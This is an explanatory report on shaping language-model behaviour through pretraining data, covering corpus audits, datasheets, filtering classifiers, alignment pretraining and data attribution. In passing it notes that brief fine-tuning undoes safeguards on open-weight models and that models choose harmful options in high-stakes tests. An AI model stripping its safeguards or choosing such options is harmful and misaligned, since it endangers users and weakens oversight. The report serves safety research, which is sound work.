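# Aligning language models through pretraining data that no one can fully inspect

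## Pretraining corpora and the ways to intervene on them

A large language model is a neural network that takes text and outputs a probability for every possible next piece of text. Its developer trains it on a very large body of writing, the pretraining corpus, much of it from the web. Most of the finished model's knowledge and many of its tendencies come from that corpus. Safety work has concentrated on later training, when the developer trains the model to act as an assistant. Some researchers now try to intervene earlier, by changing the corpus. This is difficult because a modern corpus is far too large for anyone to know its contents in detail.

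### The stages of training

Models process text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. An English token is about three quarters of a word on average. Pretraining starts with random parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine the network's output. The training program then runs the network over trillions of tokens. At each position the network assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, and the program adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. In symbols, training lowers the average of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), where xₜ is the token at position t. This expression doesn't distinguish good documents from bad ones, so a recipe, a forum quarrel and a virology protocol all change the parameters by the same rule.

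*K2-Horizon* (2026) describes six open models from a team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. The team pretrained the largest on 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics, scientific literature and multilingual text. Midtraining used the same next-token objective on about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen material: long documents, worked reasoning, code, and records of AI agents carrying out tasks. Post-training then turned the text predictor into an assistant. It combined supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitated demonstrations totalling about 330 billion tokens, with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempted tasks, a verifier scored the outcomes and training favoured whatever succeeded.

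Midtraining, the middle stage, has no settled definition. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (Liu, Neubig and Xiong, 2025) uses the term for any phase between pretraining and posttraining that adds specialised data while keeping some general text. Other researchers call it annealing. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) generally counts midtraining data as pretraining data because the training objective does not change, and this report does the same. Midtraining matters for safety work because it is short enough for a developer to redo several times from one pretrained model, while developers can rarely afford to redo pretraining.

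### Knowledge and propensities

A model's knowledge, meaning what it knows or can do, is distinct from its propensities, meaning what it tends to do. For example, a model may be able to write a convincing phishing email but almost never write one. *The Singapore Consensus* (2025), a research agenda from a conference of more than a hundred AI specialists, separates the two because a dangerous capability shows what harm is possible, while judging how likely that harm is requires a separate assessment of the system's propensity to use the capability.

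Next-token prediction can teach a network both procedures and representations of characters. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) give two examples in *The Persona Selection Model*. If a document contains the question "What is 347 × 28?" and the beginning of a worked solution, a network can predict the rest reliably only if it has learned the procedure for long multiplication. If the document is a story in which Linda asks a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants, continuing it well requires some representation of what David wants and what sort of person he is. Over trillions of tokens, the network becomes able to simulate a great many such characters, which they call personas. On their account, post-training selects and refines one of these, the Assistant. They are unsure how complete this account is, but they have found it useful for prediction.

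In 2023, Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many paraphrases of the claim that an AI assistant named Pangolin responds in German. When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it responded in German, although the training had included no demonstrations of German replies. A corpus that describes how AI systems behave may therefore shape how an AI system trained on it behaves.

Knowledge and propensities may also depend on the corpus in different ways. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text about dual-use biology (biology with both peaceful and harmful uses), and the resulting models stayed ignorant of it under attack. Other groups removed toxic text and got models that were sometimes easier to manipulate. To reconcile these results, O'Brien and colleagues speculate that precise facts come from a small subset of documents, so removing those documents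 removes the facts. They suggest that a propensity, such as rudeness or willingness to comply with a harmful request, survives the removal because it needs no precise knowledge. This explanation rests on a handful of studies that differ in more than one way.

Besides changing the corpus, developers correct models after pretraining, but these corrections tend to be shallow. O'Brien and colleagues report that a few hundred steps of further training, or fewer, can consistently undo existing safeguards on models whose parameters are public. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says one reason it works on pretraining data is that it can be hard to make a model unlearn all of its harmful information without damaging its other abilities.

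### Why nobody can read a corpus

*Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, September 2026) describes the data for a recent model from Marin, an open research project, which came to 25.25 trillion tokens in 18.71 billion documents. At 0.75 words a token, that is about 18.9 trillion words. A person reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need roughly 630,000 years to read it all. Marin's corpus is within the range Held gives for recent open-weight models, 15 to 40 trillion tokens, which would take between 375,000 and a million working years to read. Even if the person read only the carefully chosen part of a corpus, K2-Horizon's midtraining text alone would take 47,500 years.

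Reading a sample shows what is common in a corpus, but it is a poor way to find what is rare. The average Marin document is about a thousand words long and takes about four minutes to read, so one person reading full time could read about 30,000 in a year. If one document in a million gave useful help with a weapon, the corpus would contain about 18,700 such documents, but someone reading at random for a year would have only about a 3% chance of finding even one.

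Synthetic text is a further complication in newer corpora. Software pipelines generated about 10 trillion tokens of the K2-Horizon pretraining data. Presumably no person has ever read most of this text, whereas a web page at least had an author who knew what was in it.

### Documentation debt

The best-known argument that developers should not have got into this position comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021). The paper coined the term "documentation debt" for datasets that are "both undocumented and too large to document post hoc". The term adapts an idea from software engineering, where programmers who skip documentation save time now but make later work harder.

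Bender and colleagues argue that large size does not make a web corpus representative, because some groups post more than others, harassment drives some people off the large platforms, and crawlers favour sites with many incoming links. Cleaning the data can make the skew worse. One widely used corpus dropped every page containing any of about 400 banned words, most of them sexual, and they point out that such a rule also suppresses pages by and for gay and transgender people. They argue that testing the finished model does not make up for this, because automated measures of toxicity are unreliable and an auditor has to know in advance which groups and harms to test for. Without documentation, in their view, nobody can study the data well enough to mitigate its problems, including those nobody has yet noticed, and the people harmed have no recourse. They recommend that developers budget for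 documentation from the start and "only collect as much data as can be thoroughly documented within that budget".

Developers did not take the advice. How much it would have limited them depends on what counts as thorough documentation. If a person must read each item, fifty people working for two years could cover about 4 billion tokens. The largest corpus in the 2021 paper's survey of models was 745 gigabytes, which, at six bytes a word, would take one person about 4,000 working years to read. The smallest K2-Horizon model, meant for phones, was trained on 5 trillion tokens. A developer who required this reading would have no competitive language model to make safe. Under looser standards, the advice is much less drastic, and parts of it have become ordinary practice.

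The argument about unnoticed harms still holds, because a developer cannot search for a problem that nobody has thought of. Bender and colleagues' assumption that data must be documented before it can be fixed is more doubtful. It is an empirical question, and experiments from the following years bear directly on it. *The Singapore Consensus* still lists the scale of web data among the main obstacles to curating it, and calls for more research into how the contents of a corpus relate to what a model learns.

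### Four meanings of "documented"

In the strictest sense, a corpus is documented when a person has read every item in it. Scale rules this out, for the reasons just given, but it doesn't rule out the other three senses.

A looser sense requires a record of where each part came from, in which version and under what licence. Marin keeps such a catalogue for 152 datasets. Datasheets, which are structured accounts of a dataset's purpose, contents and limits, usually include one too. The work grows with the number of sources but hardly at all with the number of documents. But provenance is weak evidence about content. A document labelled "Common Crawl", after the public archive of web pages, could be nearly anything people put online, and Held warns that a portion of a dataset labelled as training material may contain the answers to a standard test.

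Developers can also describe the contents statistically, since they have enough computing power to sort every document into categories and count the results. The description is only as accurate as the sorting. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) reports that a safety classifier rated 77.4% of the documents in a large web corpus safe, 1.0% severely harmful, and the rest in between. A stronger model then re-examined 975 of the documents rated severely harmful. It confirmed the rating for 2.7% of them and judged 61% benign, including safety data sheets and source code. The classifier's percentages were precise but gave a quite misleading picture of the corpus.

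Finally, a corpus can be searchable on demand, so that anyone with access can check a particular point even though nobody knows the contents as a whole. Altemir Mariñas, Sternfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Getting Your Indices in a Row*, built a full-text index of 8.6 trillion of the 15.2 trillion tokens behind Apertus, an open Swiss model family. *OLMoTrace* (2025) presents a tool that finds, in real time, every passage in a model's answer that also occurs word for word in the model's training data. Search can also match by meaning. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes an index of about 11 billion chunks of text, each stored as a list of 1,024 numbers, from which a program retrieves the chunks closest in meaning to a given output. These searches find only what people think to look for, and outsiders cannot run them at all where the developer keeps the corpus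 private.

### The interventions and what each requires

**Filtering** uses an automatic rule or classifier to remove text before training. The filter that O'Brien and colleagues designed shows that developers need to know little about the corpus as a whole. They had a language model extract key terms from 24,453 documents on dual-use biology, then searched every training document for those terms. Documents with two or more matches could go on to a small classifier trained on about 198,000 labelled examples. About 92% of the pretraining documents passed on the word search alone. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filter individual tokens, which spares the rest of the document. Anyone using a filter has to define the harm, supply good examples of it and run a program over every document. The filter's recall is the share of harmful text it catches,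 and its precision is the share of removed text that is actually harmful. The need to define the harm is a constraint in practice. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes the removal of sexual content and unneeded personal data, but leaves tailored detection of individual harms to future training runs.

**Labelling** keeps the undesirable text and marks it. In the usual form, conditional pretraining, the developer tags each bad document, the model learns to associate that kind of text with the tag, and the developer later runs the model under the good label. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* uses a longer label, a written reflection, which it attaches to harmful documents and to a random selection of harmless ones. Labelling requires the same sorting of the corpus as filtering does, but the errors have different effects. The model can still learn from a harmless document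 that was tagged by mistake, while a harmful document that the classifier misses enters training as ordinary text.

**Rewriting** replaces a harmful document with a safer version, such as one with an explanation or a warning before a sensitive passage. This is meant to keep the information but change what the text teaches about how to treat it. Developers have to know which documents to change and what is worth keeping in each, and at this scale only another language model can make the second judgement. Nobody can check all of that model's output either, but the process that produced it is known.

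**Adding text** leaves the existing corpus as it is. When it is meant to shape how the model behaves as an AI assistant, it is a form of alignment pretraining. Tice and colleagues generated documents in which AI systems face high-stakes choices and act well, and mixed them in at about 1% of the training tokens. The resulting models chose the harmful option less often in a two-option test, even though the other 99% was not filtered. This method requires a clear idea of the behaviour wanted but almost no knowledge of the corpus. In one version of the experiment, the text was added only in midtraining and came to about 500 million tokens. By the arithmetic above, that is twelve and a half working years of reading, so a team of thirteen could read every word in a year. None of the other interventions allows such a complete check at the scale of a whole corpus. The team would still have to test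 the model to find out how strongly the existing text counteracts the added text.

**Attribution** starts from the model's behaviour and works back to the data. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) defines it as estimating how a model's output would change if a training example were removed or given a different weight. The direct method is to retrain the model without the example, which is impractical for billions of examples. Influence functions, the classic shortcut, estimate the effect from the adjustment that each example makes to the parameters. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes even these as intractable for large language models, so researchers use compressed approximations that need less compute. Attribution is well suited to harms nobody foresaw, because users don't have to know what the corpus contains before they start, though they do need access to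 it and enough compute to analyse it. The result is a list of suspect documents, which someone then has to filter, label or rewrite. Searching the corpus for word-for-word matches to an output takes much less compute, but a matching passage may have had no part in causing the output.

All of these interventions except adding text rely on a program to pick documents out of the corpus, and any such program will miss some of what it is meant to find. How much that matters depends on facts about learning that only experiments can establish. The "small subset" of documents that teaches a model a dangerous piece of knowledge might be five documents or fifty thousand. If it is five, a filter that catches 95% of the relevant text may achieve very little, and the pessimism of 2021 was justified. If it is fifty thousand, or if a little good text can outweigh a lot of bad, a developer can improve a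 corpus that no one will ever know well.

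## Audits and datasheets: what has been learned by looking at web-scale corpora

People can still try to describe a corpus that nobody can read. Some researchers have filled in datasheets, which are standard forms about where a collection came from and what it contains. Others have used programs to count what is in the text. Much of what they found surprised the people who had built the corpora.

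### The datasheet form

*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposes that every dataset come with a datasheet, as electronic components do. A component's sheet lists its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. The form for datasets has seven groups of questions: why the creators made the dataset, what it contains, how they collected it, how they cleaned and labelled it, what it is suitable for, how they distribute it and who maintains it. Some questions, such as who paid for the work, are easy to answer, but others are hard for any large collection. The creators have to state whether the data is representative of some larger set and how they checked. They also have to state whether the people in the data were told about its collection, consented to it and can withdraw that consent.

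Gebru and colleagues spent about a year revising the questions, partly with product teams at two large American technology companies. The product teams tended to avoid the legal and ethical questions when these were grouped in one section, so the researchers spread them through the form. On the advice of lawyers, the researchers also stopped asking outright whether a dataset complied with regulations and asked for the relevant facts instead.

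"Datasheets for Datasets" recommends that creators fill in a datasheet by hand, because thinking about the answers may lead them to change the dataset while they still can. The paper also says that a datasheet is not meant as "verification or proof of a dataset's composition". Its two worked examples are a set of face photographs and a set of film reviews, both small enough for a person to look through.

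### The form applied to large text collections

In *Addressing "Documentation Debt" in Machine Learning Research*, Bandy and Vincent (2021) completed a datasheet for BookCorpus years after other people had created it. BookCorpus is a set of self-published books that Google used to train BERT and OpenAI used for its GPT models. Its creators had described it in one paragraph and six summary statistics. They no longer offered it for download, so Bandy and Vincent got the files through a security hole in the creators' website.

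One person would need 33 working years to read the 985 million words of BookCorpus. Bandy and Vincent instead compared file names to find duplicates, ran a standard program to detect differences between the files, and checked by hand the five cases where the copies did not all match. Of the 11,038 books in the original description, only 7,185 were distinct. Ninety-eight files were empty, and 655 were shorter than the creators' 20,000-word minimum. By counting phrases, they also found 788 copies of a notice asking readers who had not bought the book to buy it. None of the writers had consented to this use. One of them said, "it didn't even occur to me that a machine could read my book". These fairly basic defects went unreported for about six years while the dataset was in heavy use.

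The Pile is a much larger corpus, 825 gibibytes from 22 sources, which the volunteer research group EleutherAI released at the start of 2021. Biderman, Bicheno and Gao (2022) filled in the form on the group's behalf in *Datasheet for the Pile*. They call it "impractical to systematically search through every text" to check that it is what it purports to be. They do not know how the film and television subtitles were collected or how old they are, and they have "no idea" how representative any component is of the larger set it came from. For two sources, the collection date is still the placeholder "[date]". They state that all collection ended before 1 September 2020, but they list posts from the Hacker News forum up to 20 September. Even people who had built the corpus and wanted to document it honestly could answer many of the questions only by source, and some not at all.

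Most datasets have much less documentation than this. Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing datasets and models, offers a shorter template called a dataset card. *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (Yang, Liang and Zou, 2024) examined all 24,065 dataset repositories on the site in March 2023 and found that 7,433 of them (30.9%) had a card with any text in it. Those datasets accounted for 95% of downloads. Of the cards for the 100 most downloaded datasets, 86.0% had all five recommended sections, compared with 7.9% of the cards for datasets with no downloads. A program checked for section titles with text beneath them, so these percentages don't measure whether the text was accurate. In the top 100 cards, the section on social impact, biases and limitations, which a team worried about safety would probably want to read first, made up only 2.1% of the words.

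### Counting and searching whole corpora

The other approach is to analyse the text directly. C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, contains about 156 billion tokens in 365 million documents, which Google researchers filtered from the April 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) produced some of the first documentation of C4 and recommended describing a web corpus at three levels: the metadata, the included text, and the text that the filters removed.

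"Documenting Large Webtext Corpora" counted tokens by website across all of C4. The largest single source was Google's patent search site, and US military sites contributed 33.9 million tokens. The paper also looked up a million random web addresses in the Internet Archive, which had copies of roughly 65% of C4's pages, and estimated from the earliest copies that 92% of the pages dated from 2011 to 2019. In a sample of 175,000 addresses, 51.3% of pages were on servers in the United States. India, which has one of the world's largest English-speaking populations, had 3.4% as many pages as the United States, although a server's location is only a rough guide to where a writer lives.

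Dodge and colleagues searched the text of C4 for material from standard tests of language models. Between about 2% and 25% of the reference answers for several text-generation tests appeared word for word, so a model could score well on those items by remembering them. More than a tenth of the patents in C4 came from offices that require filings in a language other than English, so machines had probably translated many of them. The team also rebuilt the corpus without applying its list of banned words, compared the two versions, and found that the list had removed writing by and about minorities at higher rates.

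In *What's in My Big Data?*, Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2024) extended this kind of audit to ten corpora totalling more than 35 terabytes. Their sixteen analyses all rest on counting and searching. They counted exactly when there were few possible values, such as websites or document lengths. For values too numerous to hold in memory, such as every sequence of ten tokens, they replaced each with a short numerical code, which two sequences would occasionally share. About half the documents were duplicates in RedPajama, an open imitation of the data behind Meta's first Llama models, and in the English part of the image-and-caption dataset LAION. More than 60% were duplicates in the Pile, mostly because its creators had deliberately repeated some sources.

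The same counts can be used to check a datasheet. One question on the form is whether any information is missing from individual items, and the answer for the Pile was "Not as far as we are aware." Elazar and colleagues needed a program to find the 7,533 documents in the Pile that consisted only of spacing characters, which are harmless in a corpus of 210 million documents.

Until recently, audits for harmful text used small samples. In *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb*, Altemir Marinas, Kucherenko and Kucharavy (2025) cite one audit of 1% of the files in Common Crawl and another of a million pages. For the Swiss project that produced Apertus, they built a search index over about 1.5 terabytes of German, French, Italian and Swiss German data from FineWeb-2, a filtered web corpus. Ordinary searches of the German part took less than a fifth of a second on average, and searches that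 tolerate misspellings took about 3.5 seconds.

Even when searches are fast, someone still has to interpret the results. When the team searched an educational subset of FineWeb for "vaccines cause autism", the top results included both pages that made the claim and pages that debunked it. A search for a rude German phrase meaning roughly "shut your face" returned a joke encyclopaedia and a shop selling a mug printed with it. The number of hits measures how often people mention something, and a page that debunks a false claim may mention it as often as a page that spreads it.

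### Rare harms found after release

LAION-5B, a list of 5.85 billion links to images with their captions, was a main source of training data for image generators such as Stable Diffusion. David Thiel's *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Stanford Internet Observatory, December 2023) reported 3,226 entries suspected of pointing to images of child sexual abuse. Outside organisations confirmed at least 1,008 of them. Thiel shortlisted entries using the safety scores that LAION distributed with the dataset, then had software compare the images with digital fingerprints of known abuse material. LAION withdrew the dataset, and in August 2024 it published a version without 2,236 links that matched lists from child-protection organisations and Stanford. By then the original had circulated for well over a year, and developers had already trained models on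 it.

The confirmed entries made up about one in 5.8 million. Someone who inspected a million randomly chosen images before release would have had about a 16% chance of seeing even one of them.

For *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of HuggingFace Training Data for Secrets*, Ayrey (2026) searched every public dataset on Hugging Face, 187 million files, for passwords and access keys. The scan found 221,303 distinct credentials that still worked, spread over 6,003 datasets. They included 223 GitHub tokens that would let a stranger rewrite the owner's code, and 8,594 database logins. Ayrey's company, Truffle Security, sells software for finding leaked keys, so it has a commercial interest in an alarming result. But the count is fairly strict, since it includes only credentials that the services accepted when the scanner tried them. Ayrey also notes that many of the databases were trivial, with names that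 suggested tutorials and side projects. The median size for one common type was 2.8 megabytes.

One key belonged to a Brazilian lending company. Someone pasted code containing it into a chatbot, and the conversation became part of a research dataset of a million conversations, which other people copied about 18 times. The dataset's creators could have described their sources perfectly without knowing the key was there.

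Both searches succeeded because software could determine whether a key opened an account or an image matched the stored fingerprint of a known one. Even so, fingerprints miss new images, and scanners miss keys in formats they weren't built to detect. There is no equally reliable test for whether a document would help someone build a weapon or teach a model a bad habit.

### Automated cataloguing

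Some developers now run much of the audit as part of building the corpus. The Marin project's software, Datakit, begins by converting the project's 152 datasets to a common format. As Held describes it, the program then removes duplicates across the whole collection, a step that cut 2.33 billion of the 18.71 billion documents, or 2.13 trillion tokens. Next it deletes every document containing a sequence of 13 words that also occurs in standard tests, which removed another 13.66 billion tokens.

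Two models sort the remaining documents into 200 buckets, one for each combination of 40 topics and five quality bands. The first, an embedding model, represents each document as a list of numbers so that documents on similar subjects lie close together, then groups them into topics that nobody defined in advance. The second, trained on labelled examples, scores each document's quality and assigns it to a band, with separate thresholds for code, prose and mathematics. To decide how heavily to draw on each bucket, the Marin team trained just over 1,000 small models on different mixtures and fitted a regression, a statistical formula that predicts test scores from the proportions in the mixture.

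A developer with this system knows far more about a corpus than the creators of BookCorpus knew about theirs, and the software can repeat the work on new data. But the team chose the buckets to raise test scores, and none of the steps measures harm. The buckets average about 115 billion tokens each, which is far too much to read. Adding a harm score to every document would be a natural next step.

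### What a clean sample proves

Suppose reviewers draw a million documents at random from a corpus and find nothing harmful. If a fraction p of the corpus is harmful, the probability that n random documents are all harmless is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is very close to e⁻ⁿᵖ when p is small. With n equal to one million, this falls to 5% when p is about 3 in a million. The reviewers can therefore say with 95% confidence that no more than about 3 documents per million are harmful. In Marin's 18.71 billion documents, that still allows for about 56,000 harmful documents.

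Larger samples lower the limit slowly. To bring it down from 56,000 documents to 100, the reviewers would need to check about 560 million documents and find none harmful. To be 95% sure that a corpus contains no harmful documents, they would have to check 95% of it and find none. These figures assume that the reviewers recognise every harmful document they see. If they recognise only half, the limit from the first sample doubles to 112,000.

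Sorting the corpus by topic before sampling makes a sample more informative. If Marin's documents were evenly spread over its 40 topics after deduplication, each topic would hold about 410 million. Finding no harmful documents in a sample of a million from one topic would put an upper bound of about 1,200 on the number in that topic. This is a sensible way to check a topic such as virology, although the result covers only the documents that the embedding model assigned to that topic.

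If 1% of a corpus is sexual content, a random sample of a million documents is enough to estimate that share to within 0.02 percentage points. Audits can therefore show that something is present and roughly how common it is, but they can't show that something rare is absent.

### Good averages and bad parts

An accurate description of a whole collection can also mislead readers about one part of it. Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026), in *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, show this with datasets that developers use to train and test models for safety, which are far smaller than pretraining corpora. They assessed each language separately in datasets that cover Hausa, Swahili or French, using a 31-field form they based on the datasheet questions. Where they could, they opened the released files and counted the items.

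The clearest case is UbuntuGuard, a safety dataset for ten African languages. Its creators machine-translated policy documents and conversations from English, scored the translations automatically and set a minimum acceptable score of 70. The Swahili policy documents scored 93.30, while the Hausa ones scored only 66.37 but were still released in a collection presented as covering all ten languages comparably. Review was nominally equal across languages, with one native speaker checking twenty examples in each.

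Onuoha and colleagues found other gaps of this kind. The public release of another dataset had 300 Hausa items, although the accompanying paper described 986. Four apparently separate Swahili datasets drew on the same pool of tweets, so a developer who treated them as separate would count the same text several times. None of the resources they examined labelled self-harm in Hausa. Each assessment was made by one person and may reflect individual judgement, but the missing items and the low score are documented.

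The same thing can happen in a pretraining corpus, where the parts are much larger. A language that made up 0.1% of Marin's 25 trillion tokens would have 25 billion tokens. If all of that text were badly translated, the share of bad text in the whole corpus would rise by only 0.1 percentage points.

### From contents to effects

Even a perfect inventory of the documents would not show how they affect a model. Dodge and colleagues approached this problem in their study of C4. They gave 294,000 questions to UnifiedQA, a model that other researchers had built by further training a model pretrained on C4. Each question named people of two ethnicities and asked, for example, which of them was a bad driver. The model tended to link "Jewish" with favourable answers and "Arab" with unfavourable ones. In C4 paragraphs that mentioned either group, 73.2% of the words expressing sentiment near "Jewish"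 were positive, compared with 65.7% near "Arab".

The two results agree in direction, but Dodge and colleagues state that they have not shown a causal link. The extra training that produced UnifiedQA or aspects of C4 that the word counts do not capture could also have contributed to the bias. The researchers suggest that choosing websites carefully might reduce the problem, since the gap was 4.5 percentage points in *New York Times* articles and absent in Al Jazeera articles. Testing this would require an experiment that trains models on different selections of websites and compares them, which is beyond the scope of an audit.

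### The case for documentation without full reading

Defenders of documentation can accept all these limits, because much of what they want, such as information about provenance, does not require reading every item. Biderman and colleagues could not vouch for individual texts in the Pile, but they reported that one component, Books3, consists almost entirely of copyrighted works. They also pointed to code for building the corpus without any component a user objects to, so a developer could exclude Books3 without reading any of the books.

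Consent also depends mainly on how a dataset's creators collect the data. Bandy and Vincent did not need to sample BookCorpus to establish that nobody had asked the writers for permission. Marin's catalogue shows how a developer can respond to objections at a much larger scale. The project keeps no public copies of its source datasets, but downloads them from their original publishers for each new build. If a publisher removes text after an opt-out request, the next build omits it too. Held acknowledges the drawback that nobody can reproduce an earlier version of the corpus exactly.

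Marin accepts datasets whose creators license them permissively or explicitly allow model training. This is a weaker form of consent than it may appear, because the largest of these datasets come from general crawls of the web, and most of the people who wrote the pages did not grant the licence. Gebru and colleagues conceded in their original proposal that there is often no way to ask for consent when data is scraped.

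The argument from accountability is stronger. Thiel could examine LAION-5B because LAION had published it, and child-protection groups could supply lists of links to remove for the same reason. Outsiders cannot check private corpora this way, which is one reason some lawmakers now require developers to disclose their sources. A record of sources is also useful inside the company. When Thiel's findings came out, a developer who had recorded which datasets went into each model could tell immediately which models had trained on LAION-5B.

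## Classifier tests: how accurately filters find harmful text

Unlike an audit, which only describes a corpus, a filter removes documents from it. Filters miss some harmful text and remove some harmless text, and even a very accurate filter can make millions of mistakes on a corpus of billions of documents.

### Kinds of filter and what they cost

The filter that takes the least compute is a blocklist. A program searches each document for banned words or phrases and removes any document that contains one, or enough of them. It doesn't account for context, so a list that includes the word "sex" removes census tables as well as pornography.

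A bag-of-words classifier takes a little more computation. fastText, a widely used example, learns a set of numbers for each word and each pair of adjacent words from documents labelled harmful or harmless. For a new document, it averages these numbers and turns the average into a score. A single rude word no longer determines the result, but the program mostly ignores word order, so it may confuse instructions for making a poison with a warning that uses the same vocabulary.

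A small language model further trained on labelled examples takes word order into account and does better on such cases. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) report in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* that running such a model takes orders of magnitude more compute than running fastText. The option that takes the most compute is to prompt a large model with a written policy and ask whether each document breaks it. This requires no training examples, and a developer can change the filter by editing the policy.

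Few developers have enough computing power to have a large model read everything. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* used a mid-sized model to write a short comment on each of 51.4 million documents, which took about 13,000 hours of graphics processor time. At that rate, a thousand processors would need more than six months to comment on Marin's 18.71 billion documents. With the most computationally demanding model considered in the paper, they would need about 36 years. Labeling a document takes less computation than commenting on it, but the model still has to read every document.

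Developers therefore arrange filters in stages, as O'Brien and colleagues did for biology. A filter that needs little compute examines everything, and a more accurate one examines only what the first flags. Suppose a word search flags 8% of a corpus, including 98% of the harmful documents. A classifier then catches 97% of the harmful documents it receives and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. Together they catch about 95% of the harmful text and wrongly remove only 0.08% of the harmless text, while the classifier reads only 8% of the corpus. The real gain is probably smaller, because a classifier is most likely to misjudge harmless documents that are full of suspicious words. The first stage needs high recall even if its precision is poor, because any harmful document it misses never reaches the classifier.

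### Precision, recall and the base rate

Precision (P) is the share of flagged documents that are harmful, and recall (R) is the share of harmful documents that the filter flags. The F1 score is their harmonic mean, 2PR/(P + R), which is low whenever either one is low. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless documents that the filter flags.

In a hypothetical example, a filter with 95% recall and a 1% false-positive rate screens a corpus of 10 billion documents, 100,000 of them harmful. The table compares these results with the filter's results on a test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless documents.

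| | Balanced test | Corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful documents | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Harmless documents | 1,000 | 9,999,900,000 |
| Harmful documents removed | 950 | 95,000 |
| Harmful documents missed | 50 | 5,000 |
| Harmless documents removed | 10 | about 100 million |
| Precision | 99% | 0.095% |
| F1 score | 0.97 | 0.002 |

The filter has the same recall and false-positive rate in both columns, and only the base rate, the share of documents that are harmful, has changed. *PhreshPhish* (2025), a study of phishing websites, gives the formula: precision = Rr / (Rr + F(1 − r)), where R is recall, F is the false-positive rate and r is the base rate. As r falls, so does precision. For half of the removed documents in this example to be harmful, the filter could wrongly flag no more than about one harmless document in 105,000. To be 95% sure of a rate that low, a tester would have to run the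 filter on more than 300,000 harmless documents without a false alarm.

Losing 100 million harmless documents may not matter much, since they are 1% of the corpus and a developer can often replace them from a larger pool. The loss is more dangerous if the mistakes cluster. If microbiology made up 2% of the corpus, for example, and all the mistakes fell on it, the filter would delete half of the microbiology documents.

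Tests of real classifiers show the same dependence on the base rate. *Baszta* (2026), which presents a safety classifier for Polish, compares results on test sets with published results on messages from real users. Two existing classifiers had precisions of 11.4% and 31.6% on the real messages, of which only a few percent were harmful. The test sets were 43.7% and 100% harmful, so a classifier cannot raise a false alarm on the second. Large prompted models also tend to flag too much. In *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (2025), they often caught more than 85% of harmful sentences when given one sentence at a time, but often fewer than 30% of the sentences they flagged were harmful.

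The safety classifier used for *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* over-flags real web text. It rates documents from 0 (safe) to 5 (very harmful). Claude Opus 4.6, a stronger model, lowered the rating of 85% of the 3s, 98% of the 4s and nearly all of the 5s. Many of the wrongly flagged pages were domain-registration records and spam written for search engines. Some of this over-flagging was deliberate, because *Safety Pretraining* (2025), for which the classifier was built, prioritized recall to keep harmful text out of its safer training sets.

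The audit covered only documents that the classifier had rated 3 or higher, so it did not measure how many harmful documents the classifier rated as safe. Recall is much harder to measure than precision. In the worked example, reviewers looking for the filter's misses would have to search the documents it kept, where about one in two million is harmful. In practice, developers measure recall on harmful documents that someone has already found or written, which may be quite unlike those in the corpus.

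### Anthropic's test of six classifiers

A study by Chen and colleagues at Anthropic shows how much that difference can matter. They compared six ways of finding information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons so that it could be removed. The simplest measured how densely a document mentioned names from a list of dangerous substances and similar terms. The others included fastText, a small language model fine-tuned on labelled examples, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet prompted with two versions of a written policy.

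The remaining method compared an ordinary model with one specialised in weapons-related text, called a canary. The score of a document d is in effect log p(d) under the canary minus log p(d) under the ordinary model. A high score means that the canary assigns the document a much higher probability than the ordinary model does, which suggests that the document resembles the harmful text the canary was trained on.

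No labelled documents were available for testing, so the researchers generated some. Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced the harmless documents by answering harmless chemistry and biology questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. A version of the same model that does not refuse requests produced the harmful ones by answering questions from WMDP, a multiple-choice test used as a proxy for weapons-related expertise. On these synthetic documents, the prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best F1 score, 0.96, followed by the small fine-tuned model at 0.94.

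Claude 3.5 Sonnet was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so the researchers scanned everything with the small model and tried adding either the list of names or a second step with the prompted classifier. They then pretrained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. They drew the filtered set from a larger pool so that both models saw the same number of examples.

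The list of names did not consistently improve results. The two-step filter, which included the top scorer from the test, failed, since models trained on its output scored slightly higher on WMDP than models trained with no filter.

Chen and colleagues suggest that the cause was distribution shift, which means that a classifier is used on different kinds of documents from those it was tested on. A change in the base rate affects only precision, but a change in the kinds of documents can also alter recall and the false-positive rate, in which case none of the test scores still apply. The test documents were synthetic answers to exam questions. Web pages are far more varied, and many mention weapons in a news story or a history lesson. The same model wrote and classified all the test documents, which may have made them unusually easy for it to classify. Chen and colleagues add that a prompt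 may convey a subtle definition of harm poorly, whereas a fine-tuned model can learn it from examples.

The classifiers' ranking on this test did not carry over to pretraining, even though the test was closely related to the goal. The harmful test documents were produced from WMDP questions, and WMDP was also used to evaluate the finished models.

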